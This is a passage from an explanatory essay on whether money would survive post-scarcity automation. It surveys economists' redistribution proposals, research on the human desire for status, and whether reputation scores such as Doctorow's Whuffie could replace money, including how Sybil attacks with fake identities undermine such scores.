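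Most of the proposed remedies involve paying people. Growiec and colleagues favour either a universal basic income funded by taxing capital, or universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a share in the machines. Imas told Patel he worries about people whose basic needs depend on whichever politician controls the payments, and said owning a share would be safer. Trammell and Patel want a steep worldwide tax on capital, and doubt that taxing land alone would do much while natural resources account for only 5 per cent of income. The difficulty with their tax is that the owners of robot factories could build the next one in whichever country taxed them least. Restrepo mentions treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns.

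Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider a later stage in which AI systems themselves use a growing share of the economy's resources. At that stage, a tax on what people consume might not raise enough, and people would be bidding against machines for energy and land.

These economists all assume that people will still use money. Under their proposals, everyone can have what the machines make because everyone has an income to buy it. That would satisfy the second step in Doctorow's premise, and it would give money a new purpose without ending the old one.

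### Peter Frase's four futures

Peter Frase, an editor at the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, treats the question as a political one. He set out his scheme in an essay, Jacobin's *Four Futures* (2011), and later in a book (Frase (2016), in *Four futures*). He assumes that machines can do all the work. What follows then depends on whether energy and raw materials are plentiful, and on whether people share them as equals or an elite controls them. The two questions give four combinations:

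| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism | Rentism |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism | Exterminism |

In rentism, machines could supply everyone for almost nothing, but the law keeps a price on what they make. Frase's example in *Four Futures* is *Star Trek*'s replicator. A company licenses the machine and forbids customers to copy it, and other companies own the patterns for everything it can produce, so Captain Picard has to pay a fee each time he asks for Earl Grey tea. Patents and copyright already work like this for medicines and films, which can cost very little to copy.

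Customers need an income to pay the fees, but nobody needs their labour, a problem that also worried the 1964 committee on cybernation. Frase suggests that a few people might still have jobs designing new things to replicate, while others might advertise them, sue over them or guard them. Machines could do much of that work too. The owners as a group would then have reason to support a guaranteed income, but each would rather the others paid for it.

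Frase suggests that people who could have anything would still collect fees because no owner would hold enough licences to do without everyone else's. He also thinks many owners would want the power itself, writing that "having power over others is, for many powerful people, its own reward" (quoted in the New Statesman). The scenario resembles Damon Knight's *A for Anything*, except that Frase's elite uses lawyers first.

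Song's results depend on competition between producers, and Song concedes that a firm with market power could keep its price well above its costs even after those costs had fallen to almost nothing. Rentism could therefore exist even if the technology worked, as long as people kept obeying the laws that support it. But those laws would have to be stricter than they are now, because most patents last about twenty years, after which anyone can use the invention, and people can give away their own designs, as the walkaways do in Doctorow's novel. Rentism would be fragile unless the owners lengthened the terms or kept inventing things that people preferred to the free versions.

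Frase places Whuffie under communism, where goods are plentiful and available to everyone. He values Doctorow's novel because its characters still have conflicts and hierarchies, which he thinks *Star Trek* mostly lacks. Like Doctorow, he sees that reputation accumulates much as capital does. His ideal is a society with many separate kinds of esteem, in which "one can't use one kind of status to buy another", so a famous musician would have no advantage in politics.

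Whuffie fits this ideal badly, because the esteem that Dan earns as a missionary also gets him restaurant tables. Personal weighting reduces this problem a little, but a score that determines who can use a lift or get a hotel room is still the kind of master ranking that Frase objects to in money. He compares billionaires who keep earning more than they can ever spend to people collecting Whuffie, except that the billionaires' score depends on other people going without.

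Money survives in at least one of his egalitarian futures. In the one he calls socialism, machines do the work but energy and materials are short. Everyone has a right to an equal wage, which pays for the resources that go into the replicator. People can trade one kind of permit for another, and the state sets prices to keep total resource use within what the planet can stand. This is close to Bellamy's equal credit, with machines in place of the industrial army. Exterminism, the bleakest of the four, has no such arrangement. The rich live as comfortably as people would under communism, and because they no longer need workers, they have little reason to keep the poor alive.

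### Could money stop mattering to most people?

Lakeshores and concert seats could still have prices in a world where most people hardly think about money. Elon Musk and others predict that money will become irrelevant. The more careful claim is that it would matter little once necessities were nearly free.

The lives of very rich people give this some support. Frase borrows an observation from Charles Stross that most goods are in effect already free to them, because food, travel and housing cost so little compared with what they have. If machines and a fair distribution put everyone in that position, people might use money about as often as they now use an auction house. The 99 per cent figure from the lakeside example doesn't rule this out, because it measures where the money goes, not how many people spend it. A few thousand determined bidders could account for nearly all the spending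 while everyone else ignored the lake.

Housing is the hardest necessity to make free, because everybody has to live somewhere and some places are better than others. Automation might help, since many people pay high rents to live near their jobs, and without jobs they could move to a robot-built house in Montana. Some would stay in the city for its people or theatres and go on paying. Others have parents, friends or a language that tie them to an expensive place, and for them the rent would be a necessity that machines could not make cheaper.

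The argument that money would become marginal also assumes that people's wants stop growing at some point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Deep Utopia* (2024), much as Keynes did about relative needs, that wants for status goods may never be satisfied. Doubling everyone's income leaves their ranking unchanged. Imas makes the same argument in economics, that comparative wants are hard to satisfy, though he grants that people's limited time must limit these wants at some point. On this view, people who had every comfort would still spend whatever they could to get ahead of others.

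Bostrom's argument gives a good reason to expect that people will keep competing, but not that they will compete with money. Chess players compete fiercely for a title that nobody can buy. Money matters where the prize is for sale, and a society could choose to allocate its lakeside plots without selling them.

Song considers one such way, in which everyone gets the same number of non-transferable points to spend on the scarce good. Equal points give everyone equal access, which a market does not do when incomes are unequal. But they are the best arrangement only if everyone wants the good equally. Suppose a keen swimmer and a man who dislikes water both get two weeks a year at the lake. He would gladly trade his fortnight for something he wanted more, such as her seat at the opera, and both would be happier, but the rule against transfers forbids it. If the authorities relax the rule, people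 will look for something that everyone accepts in exchange, as the concertgoers do in *Look to Windward*.

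## Do people still compete for status once their material wants are met?

Song's points would give everyone the same time at the lake, but some swimmers would still want to be the fastest. Doctorow's premise depends on people in general still wanting status, because esteem can hardly replace money among people who have stopped caring about esteem. Keynes thought relative needs might be insatiable, and Bostrom argues much the same about status goods, but neither tested the idea. Psychologists, economists and anthropologists have tested parts of it. They could not study a whole society without material wants, so their evidence comes from people who still lived with money, shortage or both.

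### Is the wish for status basic?

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed research from psychology, sociology, economics and public health in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* In their account, people freely grant status to someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. A manager who got the job through an uncle and whom nobody respects therefore has power but no status.

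Under one definition, a motive must pass four tests to count as fundamental. Satisfying it must affect people's long-term happiness or health. It must drive many kinds of behaviour. People must want the thing for its own sake, so a child's wish for ice cream fails because it comes from hunger. The motive must also appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

On the first test, one set of studies found that people who were more respected by their friends, colleagues and neighbours were happier. Someone one standard deviation higher in status was on average 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. The researchers also followed business students into their first jobs. Those who gained respect became happier, and those who lost it became less happy. Because happy people may also attract respect, the researchers then ran an experiment in which people imagined talking to somebody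 with much more or much less standing than themselves. Those who imagined somebody with less standing reported greater well-being. Imagining high standing for a few minutes is very different from having it for years, but the three results agree.

People also care how others rank and judge them. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title, and filing clerks, for example, liked the title "data storage specialist". A review of 208 stress experiments found that people released over three times as much of the stress hormone cortisol when others might judge them badly, such as while doing sums in front of an audience, as when no one was judging them.

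Anderson and colleagues argue that people don't seek status only to be liked, as some psychologists think. Status still predicted happiness in every study that also measured how well a person's group accepted them. People also avoid asking for help, for fear of looking incompetent, even though asking tends to make others like them.

The evidence is thinnest on the fourth test, and the reviewers admit that cross-cultural research is scant. Their best source is a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, in which feeling respected was associated with greater happiness in every region. But respondents only had to say whether others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something, and everyone in a town could truthfully say yes. The survey is good evidence that people everywhere want esteem, but it barely covers whether they want more of it than their neighbours have.

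*Striving for superiority* tested this directly in a laboratory experiment, in which 226 participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had equal status. Doctorow's premise depends on this competitive motive, but the evidence here comes from one short experiment. In another study that the 2015 review covers, only 55 per cent of people wanted to be at or near the top of the groups they belonged to. Follow-up work suggested that the others chose a lower rank because they thought the group expected it of them. That explanation is consistent with the theory that everyone wants status, but it also implies that a group's expectations can outweigh that desire.

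### Prestige and dominance

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) explains why people defer to others without being forced to. Humans learn most of what they know from one another, and the best way to learn to build a canoe is to spend time with someone who builds good ones. The builder gains nothing from having learners around, so the learners offer flattery, gifts and small services in return for being allowed to stay. Natural selection favoured those who could pick out the most skilful people and get close to them.

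The two anthropologists call this freely given deference prestige, and contrast it with dominance, which people gain by force or threats. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, reviews growing evidence that intimidation still shapes human hierarchies and works separately from prestige.

A reputation economy assumes that people will compete for prestige. Abundance would remove one common means of domination, since nobody could threaten to sack a worker or cut off a family's food. But people could still dominate others by force. The slave owners in Damon Knight's *A for Anything* have unlimited goods and don't need anyone's good opinion.

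### What people will give up for rank

In 1998 the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students, staff and academics at the Harvard School of Public Health. The respondents chose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 a year and everyone else $25,000. In the other they would earn $100,000 and everyone else $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they could buy half as much but would earn more than everyone else.

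Respondents cared most about their relative position on attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least on holidays. In a later survey by the same pair, they cared more about relative income and house size than about relative health and safety. Solnick's later work suggests that Americans want only to be "just ahead of the Joneses", as the University of Vermont, where she taught, put it.

The choices were hypothetical, so respondents gave up no real money. Choosing the first world also makes sense for a reason that has little to do with vanity, since someone who earns less than everyone else will be outbid for every harbour flat, however much their salary buys in the shops. People who care about relative income may only be thinking about Hirsch's crowded goods. If so, they would stop caring if the flats were allocated by lottery.

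The platinum card experiments avoid both problems because real customers spent their own money on something with no practical use. In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017) worked with a large Indonesian bank whose platinum card is open only to people with high incomes. They offered 835 customers a paid upgrade, either to the platinum card or to a plain-looking card with the same benefits at the same price. Of the customers offered the platinum card, 21.0 per cent accepted, compared with 13.7 per cent for the plain card. This gap of 7.3 points is about twice the rise in take-up when the bank called back people who had refused the plain card and offered them a 25 per cent discount.

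Platinum customers used the card more in bars and restaurants, where other people could see it. Nearly half of those who paid for a restaurant meal with it were passing up discounts or cash back on another card they owned.

The economists then offered 93 platinum holders a more expensive "diamond" card with no extra benefits. When they mentioned that the bank had recently lowered the income needed for platinum, the share who accepted rose from 22 to 41 per cent. The sample is small, but the result fits Stross's "law" about redefining scarcity, since more platinum holders wanted a new card once the old one was easier to get.

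However, the card shows other diners that its owner has a high income, and customers paid for it because they lived among people impressed by income. It would give its owner no status where income meant nothing. A last experiment suggests that even the desire for status symbols can vary. Bursztyn and colleagues asked some of 405 online participants to write about an event that had made them proud, and those people then showed less interest in vouchers for luxury clothes. A similar test on 167 bank customers found a similar pattern but was too small to be conclusive. If the result holds, people with other grounds for self-respect may compete less for status.

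### Richer neighbours

In a 2005 study, the economist Erzo Luttmer matched interviews with about 10,000 Americans to average earnings in the districts where they lived. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same loss of happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income, and the link was stronger among people who spent more time with their neighbours.

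People choose where to live, though, and someone who stretches their budget to live in a rich suburb may be anxious for other reasons. A lottery avoids this difficulty because chance decides which streets win. *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011) studied the Dutch Postcode Lottery, which draws a postcode every week and gives cash and a new BMW to ticket holders who live there.

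According to a draft of the study quoted on the economist Chris Blattman's blog, living next door to a winner raised a household's chance of buying a car within six months by nearly seven percentage points. Hardly any of the people who won the BMW still had one six months later. The neighbours may have been acting on useful information, such as a recommendation for a dealer, instead of trying to keep up with the winners. *Interpersonal Effects in Consumption*, a study of car buying by every resident of two Finnish provinces, found that people's purchases strongly followed those of their nearest neighbours, and concluded that most of the evidence pointed to shared information rather than envy.

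The Dutch researchers also found that people were no less happy after a neighbour won. Collins, in *When your neighbour wins the lottery*, points out that this is hard to reconcile with theories in which happiness depends on relative income. Luttmer's result and the Dutch one may both be right, since a neighbour's stroke of luck is easier to bear than living for years beside people with better jobs. The lottery study is the stronger test of cause and effect, but it covers only the effect of a single windfall over a few months.

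In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that Americans had become much richer since the Second World War without becoming happier, though within any one year richer Americans were happier than poorer ones. His explanation, which Anderson and colleagues share, was that people judge their incomes against other people's. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the facts in 2008, finding that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives and that satisfaction generally rose as countries' economies grew. Economists still disagree, partly because the answer depends on which countries they include and for how many years.

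Researchers have come closer to agreement on whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday mood improved with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who used a phone app to ask people at odd moments how they felt, found that mood kept improving above that level. Kahneman and Killingsworth re-examined the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third author, and reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only for the unhappiest fifth or so, at around $100,000. For everyone else, each doubling of income continued to bring a similar or larger rise in happiness.

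Nobody has found an income above which more money stops helping most people. It is harder to say why the extra money helps. If it helps because of what it buys, machines that make everything for everyone could satisfy people, but they couldn't if it helps by putting people ahead of others. Luttmer's study supports the second explanation and the Dutch lottery study does not. Both explanations are probably partly right.

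### Giving things away to win

All these studies come from economies where money is the usual measure of success. Anthropologists have described people who competed for status in other ways, and one case is especially relevant because goods suddenly became plentiful.

The Kwakwaka'wakw, who live on the Pacific coast of Canada, held feasts called potlatches, where a chief gave away blankets, canoes and other wealth in front of invited guests. The gifts confirmed his right to a name and a rank, and a rival who couldn't match them lost face. In *Fighting with Property* (1950), the anthropologist Helen Codere traced how the feasts changed after European traders arrived. The fur trade brought in factory-made blankets, and wages let people buy more. At the same time, diseases from Europe killed most of the population, so a much larger share of the survivors could claim one of the fixed number of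 ranked names. The largest potlatches grew from hundreds of blankets to many thousands.

Greater wealth did not reduce the rivalry at potlatches and may have increased it. Later anthropologists think Codere and others overstated the rivalry, since potlatches also marked marriages and deaths and gave people witnesses to what they had inherited. The epidemics make it hard to know how much of the change came from the greater supply of blankets. The Canadian government thought the custom wasteful and banned it from 1885 to 1951, but families kept holding potlatches in secret.

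In the kula, which Bronislaw Malinowski described in *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922), men sailed long distances between islands off New Guinea to exchange shell valuables. Necklaces travelled round the islands in one direction and armbands in the other. Nobody could keep a famous piece for long, but having held it made a man renowned. On the same trips the men haggled over food and pots, but they kept this barter strictly separate from the kula. Others criticized a man who was too grasping over shells for doing kula as if it were barter.

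The islanders competed hard for renown but got their pots some other way, whereas Whuffie brings its owner both admiration and restaurant tables. People can evidently want admiration without using it to decide who gets goods.

### Keeping the hunter modest

Sahlins based his account of contented hunter-gatherers partly on the foragers of the Kalahari desert. Richard Lee, a Canadian anthropologist who lived with the !Kung there in the 1960s, bought them the biggest ox he could find for Christmas. For days, people told him that it was a bag of bones and that they would go to bed hungry. The ox fed everybody, with meat to spare.

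One of the men told Lee that they talked this way about any large kill. A young man who brings home a lot of meat begins to think of himself as a chief, so the others call his meat worthless to cool his heart. An animal's meat also belongs to the owner of the arrow that killed it, and hunters often use each other's arrows, which spreads the credit.

Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, argues that such customs are typical of nomadic foragers. In his view, foragers have ambitious people too, but the rest of the band acts together to keep anyone from giving orders. They first mock or ignore a person who tries, then move away from him, and in extreme cases kill him. If Boehm is right, foragers constantly work to stay equal, and even people with few unmet wants have to be kept from dominating others.

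These customs restrain boasting and bossing people around more than they restrain esteem. A band knows who its best hunters are, and people want to camp with them. Ridicule also works best in a group of a few dozen who meet every day. As in *The Dispossessed*, the restraint comes from public opinion, which can be as hard on an original person as on a bully. Still, these customs have kept chiefs from emerging among people armed with poisoned arrows, which is good evidence that competition for rank can take a mild form.

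### People who already have enough

People who live free of want in societies where most do not might seem the best guide to life after scarcity. Among them, aristocrats most clearly support Doctorow's premise. At Versailles under Louis XIV, nobles who had never gone hungry competed for the honour of holding a candlestick while the king undressed, and duchesses guarded the right to sit on a stool in front of the queen. Stools were not scarce, but court rules restricted who could sit on one. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen described rich families of his own day who displayed their rank through conspicuous waste and learned useless accomplishments to prove that they had time to spare.

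Some people with enough to live on compete much less for status than others. Although some retired people fight bitterly over a bowls club committee, Americans over 65 watch television for more than four hours a day on average, and presumably few do so for prestige. Lottery winners also mostly live quietly. Researchers in Sweden found that winners cut their working hours only slightly, and that those with large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over ten years later. Dutch winners spent their money on cars and other durable goods, and those who won a BMW generally exchanged it for cash.

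We can't generalize much from any of these people. The king's favour brought pensions and offices as well as honours, and many courtiers needed the money to pay their debts. Heirs grow up among people who admire wealth, and have servants and employees who must be polite to them. Retired people have already had a career in which to make a name, and may be tired or ill. Lottery winners keep the friends and habits they had before. All of them also belong to a minority, and part of their satisfaction may come from not having to work while other people do, which would be impossible in a society where machines had freed everyone.

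### One ranking or many

The research gives good reason to think that people in a post-scarcity society would still want others to think well of them, and that many would want to rank above others. The evidence that they would all compete by the same measure of status is much weaker.

Different groups grant status for different skills. A football team looks up to its best players, but their speed wouldn't earn them status on a team of engineers. In a university research group that a sociologist studied in the 1950s, technical skill determined who ranked highest, and income didn't matter. Henrich and Gil-White's theory would predict this, because learners defer to whoever can teach them what they want to know, and that varies from one learner to another.

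People also seek status by choosing which groups to join. In experiments that Anderson and colleagues review, most participants would rather work in a middling organization where their profession ranked high than in a prestigious one where it ranked lower. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1985 that firms can pay their best workers less than they are worth because those workers enjoy being the best at the firm. A person who is losing one contest for status can often join another, and a society with more free time would probably have more of these contests.

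Some kinds of status carry over from one field to another. Others tend to assume that rich or well-educated people are competent at other things, and a film star gets good tables from waiters who have never seen the films. Money also pushes people towards a single ranking, because nearly everyone wants it and it can buy what different groups admire. That pressure would weaken if money mattered less. A champion angler and a brilliant cellist could each be the most admired person in their own circle, and nobody would have a reason to rank one above the other unless both wanted the same scarce thing, such as a particular flat on the harbour.

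## Could a reputation score do the work of money?

When an angler and a cellist want the same flat on the harbour, a society with money can sell it to whoever will pay more. Doctorow's characters would look up who has more Whuffie. Economists also have a theory in which a public record of people's conduct could do everything that money does.

### Money as a record of gifts

The economist Narayana Kocherlakota (1998), in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, imagines that John has apples and wants bananas. Paul wants the apples but has no bananas, so he pays John in money, and John uses it to buy bananas from George. Kocherlakota then describes the same events as gifts, first from John to Paul and then from George to John. The money is useless in itself, and only shows George that John has done his share of giving. If George could look up everything John had ever given and received, he could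 hand over the bananas without seeing any money.

The same reasoning applies to any economy that uses money. If people had no money but could all see a complete history of past transactions, they could keep an imaginary balance for each person. The balance would rise when that person gives something and fall when they receive something, and people could treat a high balance like a full wallet. Kocherlakota adds no courts or police to the version without money, so people in both versions cooperate only because it is in their own interest. He concludes that none of money's three usual functions strictly requires money.

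His more technical paper, *Money is Memory* (1996), proves that whatever people can achieve with money they can also achieve with full knowledge of one another's histories. The reverse is not always true. If a fire destroys a farmer's banknotes, she is poor, but a record would still show that she had supplied grain for forty years.

A complete record also has the drawback of revealing more about a person than money does. Kocherlakota's example is a person with an inherited risk of heart disease. An insurer who could see all of that person's past medical purchases might work out the risk and refuse to cover them, but could learn almost nothing from the money in their pocket.

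Kocherlakota's theorem is good evidence that a perfect ledger could replace notes and coins, but it doesn't show that esteem could. His ledger records what people have done, and a person's balance falls whenever they receive something, which makes it much closer to a public bank account than to Whuffie. Whuffie measures how people feel about someone, so eating dinner doesn't lower Julius's score.

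### Helping people who help others

A model from evolutionary biology comes closer to esteem, because nobody loses standing by receiving help. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998), players meet in random pairs, and one player in each pair can help the other at a cost *c* to provide a larger benefit *b*. Helping raises the helper's public score by one point, and refusing lowers it by one. Each player has a minimum score that a stranger must meet to receive help. Players who do well have more offspring, who inherit that minimum.

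In one simulation of 100 players, a player who received help gained ten times what the helper gave up, and each player had only two or three encounters in a lifetime. After 166 generations, every player was helping anyone whose score was zero or better. Two players hardly ever met twice, so helpers gained because their good scores brought them help from others, not because the people they had helped returned the favour.

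When offspring in the model could occasionally adopt a new rule, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Selective helpers drove out the selfish players. Players who helped everybody then became more common by chance, and selfish players returned to exploit them. For cooperation to last, the probability that a player knows the other's score must also exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit, *c/b*.

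Automation should make that condition easy to meet for most favours, since people lose almost nothing by giving away something a machine made. It is much harder to meet for goods that remain scarce. Suppose Ana has a concert seat that is worth 9 to her and 10 to Dan. The ratio of her loss to his gain is 0.9, so people would have to know one another's scores more than nine times in ten. If Ana and Dan valued the seat equally, the ratio would be 1, and the condition could not be met because no probability can exceed 1.

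The scoring rule is also crude. A player loses a point for any refusal, so refusing to help a known cheat makes the player look a little more like a cheat. Loiseau's *Network Economics* lecture notes (2016) describe a better rule, in which players keep their good standing by cooperating with others in good standing and refusing everyone else. In a group of a thousand, this can keep people honest if they care about the next round at least half as much as the present one. If they remembered only who had cheated them personally, they would have to care about the next round about 99.9 per cent as much, because a cheat would rarely meet the same victim again.

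Reputation is therefore very good at getting strangers to treat one another well, but it is not enough to decide which of several well-behaved strangers should have the last seat.

### A score with no unit

Like Whuffie's users, Ana and Eve each calculate a personal score for Dan by weighting other people's opinions of him. Ben rates Dan 0.9 and Cleo rates him 0.1.

| | Trust in Ben | Trust in Cleo | Dan's score |
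|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 | (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74 |
| Eve | 0.1 | 0.9 | (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.18 |

If a concert hall admits anyone with a score above 0.5, Dan gets in when Ana is working the door but not when Eve is, whereas a $50 ticket costs him the same whoever sells it.

Praise is also unlimited, as it is under Whuffie, and Dan loses nothing when he uses his score to get a seat. If 5,000 people with good scores want 1,000 seats, the hall can raise the pass mark until only 1,000 qualify, but much the same 1,000 people will then qualify for later concerts. With money, someone who pays a high price for one concert has less to spend on the next, so they have to decide which matters more.

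Designers can make praise scarcer by giving everyone a fixed amount of trust to divide among the people they know, so that Ben's good opinion of Dan leaves less for others. They can also make people risk something when they judge. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, designed a system called MagMell in which researchers stake some of their own reputation on their assessments of other people's papers. They can't transfer reputation, and whatever they lose on a bad assessment disappears. Prost has tested the design only on made-up data, where it could seldom settle a criticism because the evidence it needed was rarely available.

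Both repairs borrow a feature of money. If the designers went further and charged Dan the same number of points for a seat whoever was on the door, they would have built something very like Kocherlakota's balance. People might earn the points by being admired, but they would budget them and save them for a better concert, as they do with money.

### A hundred false friends

Dan might also try to raise his score with a Sybil attack, in which someone cheats a reputation system by creating many false identities that vouch for one another. If the concert hall used a plain average, Dan would start at 0.50, halfway between Ben's rating and Cleo's. If he then created 100 false accounts that each rated him at 1, his average would rise to (0.9 + 0.1 + 100) ÷ 102, or about 0.99. Ana's score for him would still be 0.74 and Eve's would still be 0.18, because neither trusts any of the new accounts.

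Personal scores resist this attack, but they don't produce the single ranking of everybody that the concert hall needs. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina tried to produce a single ranking that cheats could not easily corrupt. They were working on file-sharing networks, where malicious members answered requests with damaged or fake files.

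EigenTrust starts with each member's ratings of the others, calculated as the number of good downloads from a member minus the number of bad ones. It counts negative ratings as zero, then scales each member's ratings to add up to 1. Next, as in Ana's calculation, it weights the opinions of a member's friends by how much the member trusts them. It then adds the opinions of friends' friends, and so on outwards. After enough rounds, all the members arrive at the same list of scores, so Ana and Eve would agree about Dan.

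A gang whose members rate only one another highly could still accumulate trust in each round. EigenTrust therefore always reserves part of the weight for a few "pre-trusted" members, such as the network's founders. In simulations, the system greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70 per cent of members belonged to a gang. Kamvar and colleagues stress that the scheme depends on the pre-trusted members and fails if any of them joins the gang, but they left open how best to choose them. The choice matters little for music files, but in a society that allocated homes by score, making it would be one of the most powerful jobs.

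Two years later, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that something like this is unavoidable. They called a scoring rule symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and gives no one a special position. No symmetric rule can guarantee that fake accounts will never improve their creator's rank. Suppose Dan copies the whole network, with a fake account for every real person and the same ratings between them. A symmetric rule must give the copy of the top-ranked person the same score as the original, so Dan now owns one of the two top accounts. Loiseau notes that the result holds even if an attacker is limited to one fake account.

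Scoring rules that start from a particular person can resist fake accounts better, and Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* treats full personalization as necessary for doing so. A society could also get a single ranking by calculating everyone's score from one fixed starting point, such as the mayor, but the scores would then depend heavily on whom the mayor liked.

Max-flow, one of the rules Cheng and Friedman studied, treats trust like water in pipes. Suppose Ana's trust in Ben is a pipe that carries 8 litres a minute, and Ben's trust in Dan is a pipe that carries 5. Then 5 litres a minute can flow from Ana to Dan, so Ana's score for Dan is 5. If Dan invents 100 people and connects himself to them with enormous pipes, no more than 5 litres a minute can reach any of them, so none can score higher than Dan.

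But each fake can have a score as high as Dan's. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that this lets an attacker collect far more than they have earned, because every account can make its own claim. If the concert hall gives a seat to anyone with a score of 5, Dan and his 100 fakes can get 101 seats. Money doesn't have this problem, because if Dan splits $50 among 100 accounts, each holds only 50 cents.

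Stannat and colleagues propose conditions under which an attacker who wants unlimited help must also give unlimited help. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) goes further, proving a strong guarantee for one system under very pessimistic assumptions. Christiano compared most existing systems to cryptography before it had a proper theory, because they relied on secret methods or stayed out of high-stakes uses, which a reputation economy could hardly avoid.

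A government could remove most fake identities by registering every citizen once. John Douceur, who introduced the term "Sybil attack" in 2002, showed that without such a central authority, nobody can rule out fakes under realistic conditions. This is a problem for the fictional societies that rely on reputation because they have no government. Even with perfect registration, a hundred real friends could agree to praise one another.

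The usual substitute for registration is to require something that costs money for each account, such as a verified phone number. But one number can often verify several accounts. Suppose a number costs $1 and works for five accounts, and each account costs another 10 cents to set up. A designer who assumes one number per account expects each fake to cost $1.10, but an attacker who uses the number five times pays 30 cents for each account. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) use published prices for phone verification to calculate that designers who count this way overestimate the cost of fakes by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also cite a study of Google's phone-verified accounts in which 58 per cent of the abusive accounts used numbers shared by five or more accounts.

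### Sharing out a thousand seats

A reputation score can be worth using even if it has faults, since every other way of handing out scarce things has faults too. Suppose a hall has 1,000 seats for a premiere and 5,000 people want to go.

| Method | Fairness | Information | Openness to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Favours the rich unless incomes are similar | Shows what each person would give up for a seat | Fakes seldom help |
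| Queue | Favours people with free time and good health | Shows who will wait longest | People send someone, or something, to wait for them |
| Lottery | Gives everyone the same chance | Shows nothing about who cares most | Very open to fakes |
| Vote | Favours the popular | Shows whom others want to reward | Open to fakes and pacts |
| Machine planning | Depends on the goal that people set for it | Could combine everything people reveal | People exaggerate their wishes |
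| Reputation score | Favours people already well known | Shows past conduct, but not who wants to go | Open to fakes, or else different for every viewer |

A price reveals the most, because it makes each person compare the concert with everything else they might buy. When incomes are very unequal, though, a high bid may show only that the bidder is rich. Bellamy avoids this problem by giving everyone equal credit. Fake identities can be a problem for prices too. *Diffusion auctions* reward buyers for inviting other buyers, and *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (2026) describes how a buyer can win more often or collect more rewards by posing as several people.

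A queue requires people to spend time waiting, and nobody else gains that time. Queues might be fairer after automation than they are now, because people without jobs would have more equal amounts of free time. But people would also have robots that could wait in line for them, which might undo this benefit.

A lottery is the easiest method to defend to the losers. With 5,000 honest entrants, each has a one in five chance of a seat. If Dan enters under his own name and 100 false ones, he can expect about 20 seats. A lottery therefore needs a reliable list of who exists, but no other information about them. Some seats will go to people who hardly care about attending, and if they can pass on their tickets, they will trade them, as Banks's concertgoers did.

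Voting on which of 5,000 candidates deserve to go would be tiring, and most voters would know only a few of them. Voting works better for questions about the concert itself, such as whether to play it twice.

Machine planning looks more promising than it once did. An AI system that knew people's tastes well might notice that one applicant for a concert seat has loved the composer for years while another is only curious. But people would soon learn which behavior it rewarded, and would play the composer's music without listening to it. Planners can limit this by making people rank their wishes, so that asking for the concert means giving up a chance at something else. Programs that assign indivisible goods from such rankings already exist, but *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) notes that the analysis behind one of them assumes each account is a real person.

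Reputation is a much better basis for deciding who should be trusted with something than for deciding who should enjoy it. A reputation score is a poor way to allocate scarce concert seats, because the most admired person in town may be bored by symphonies, and the rest of the audience's enjoyment doesn't depend on the merits of whoever sits in row F. The conductor's post is just as scarce, but everyone in the hall benefits if it goes to somebody who conducts well, and a record of past concerts is the best available guide to that. Similarly, the owner of a rare violin wants to know how a borrower has treated other violins.

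Harbour flats fall somewhere in between. Neighbours may reasonably care whether a new resident plays the drums at night, but once a few thousand applicants have shown that they don't, a score does little to help choose among them.

### A score alongside money

A hall could, for example, ban people who disrupted earlier concerts and hold a lottery among everybody else. Reputation works well for setting a low pass mark like this, and few people would fight to improve a score that was already good enough. Scores can complement money in a similar way, since buyers can use them to decide whom to trust before they pay.

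One recent system builds such a score from payments alone. AI programs now buy small online services from one another, usually for about a cent, but have no easy way to tell honest sellers from frauds. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 66 million of these payments, worth $6.1 million. Its system finds buyers who pay the same sellers as a given buyer, then recommends the other sellers they pay.

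An attacker can create any number of false buyers, but they count only if they spend real money at honest sellers that the target already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fraudulent seller with no real customers can never score higher than the amount the attacker has spent in this way. They tested three versions on 813 buyers. Under the best version, an attacker would have to spend $8,259, about 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent altogether, to put a fraudulent seller at the top of every buyer's list. Under a standard method that counts how many similar buyers use a seller, the same attack costs $358. The two methods predicted about equally well which new seller a buyer would choose next, and the first guess of each was right nearly a quarter of the time.

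This is an impressive answer to the Sybil problem, but it works because payments are costly to fake. Without money there would be no payments to count. A buyer who has never paid anyone gets no recommendations, and a new seller has no score until somebody risks buying from it.

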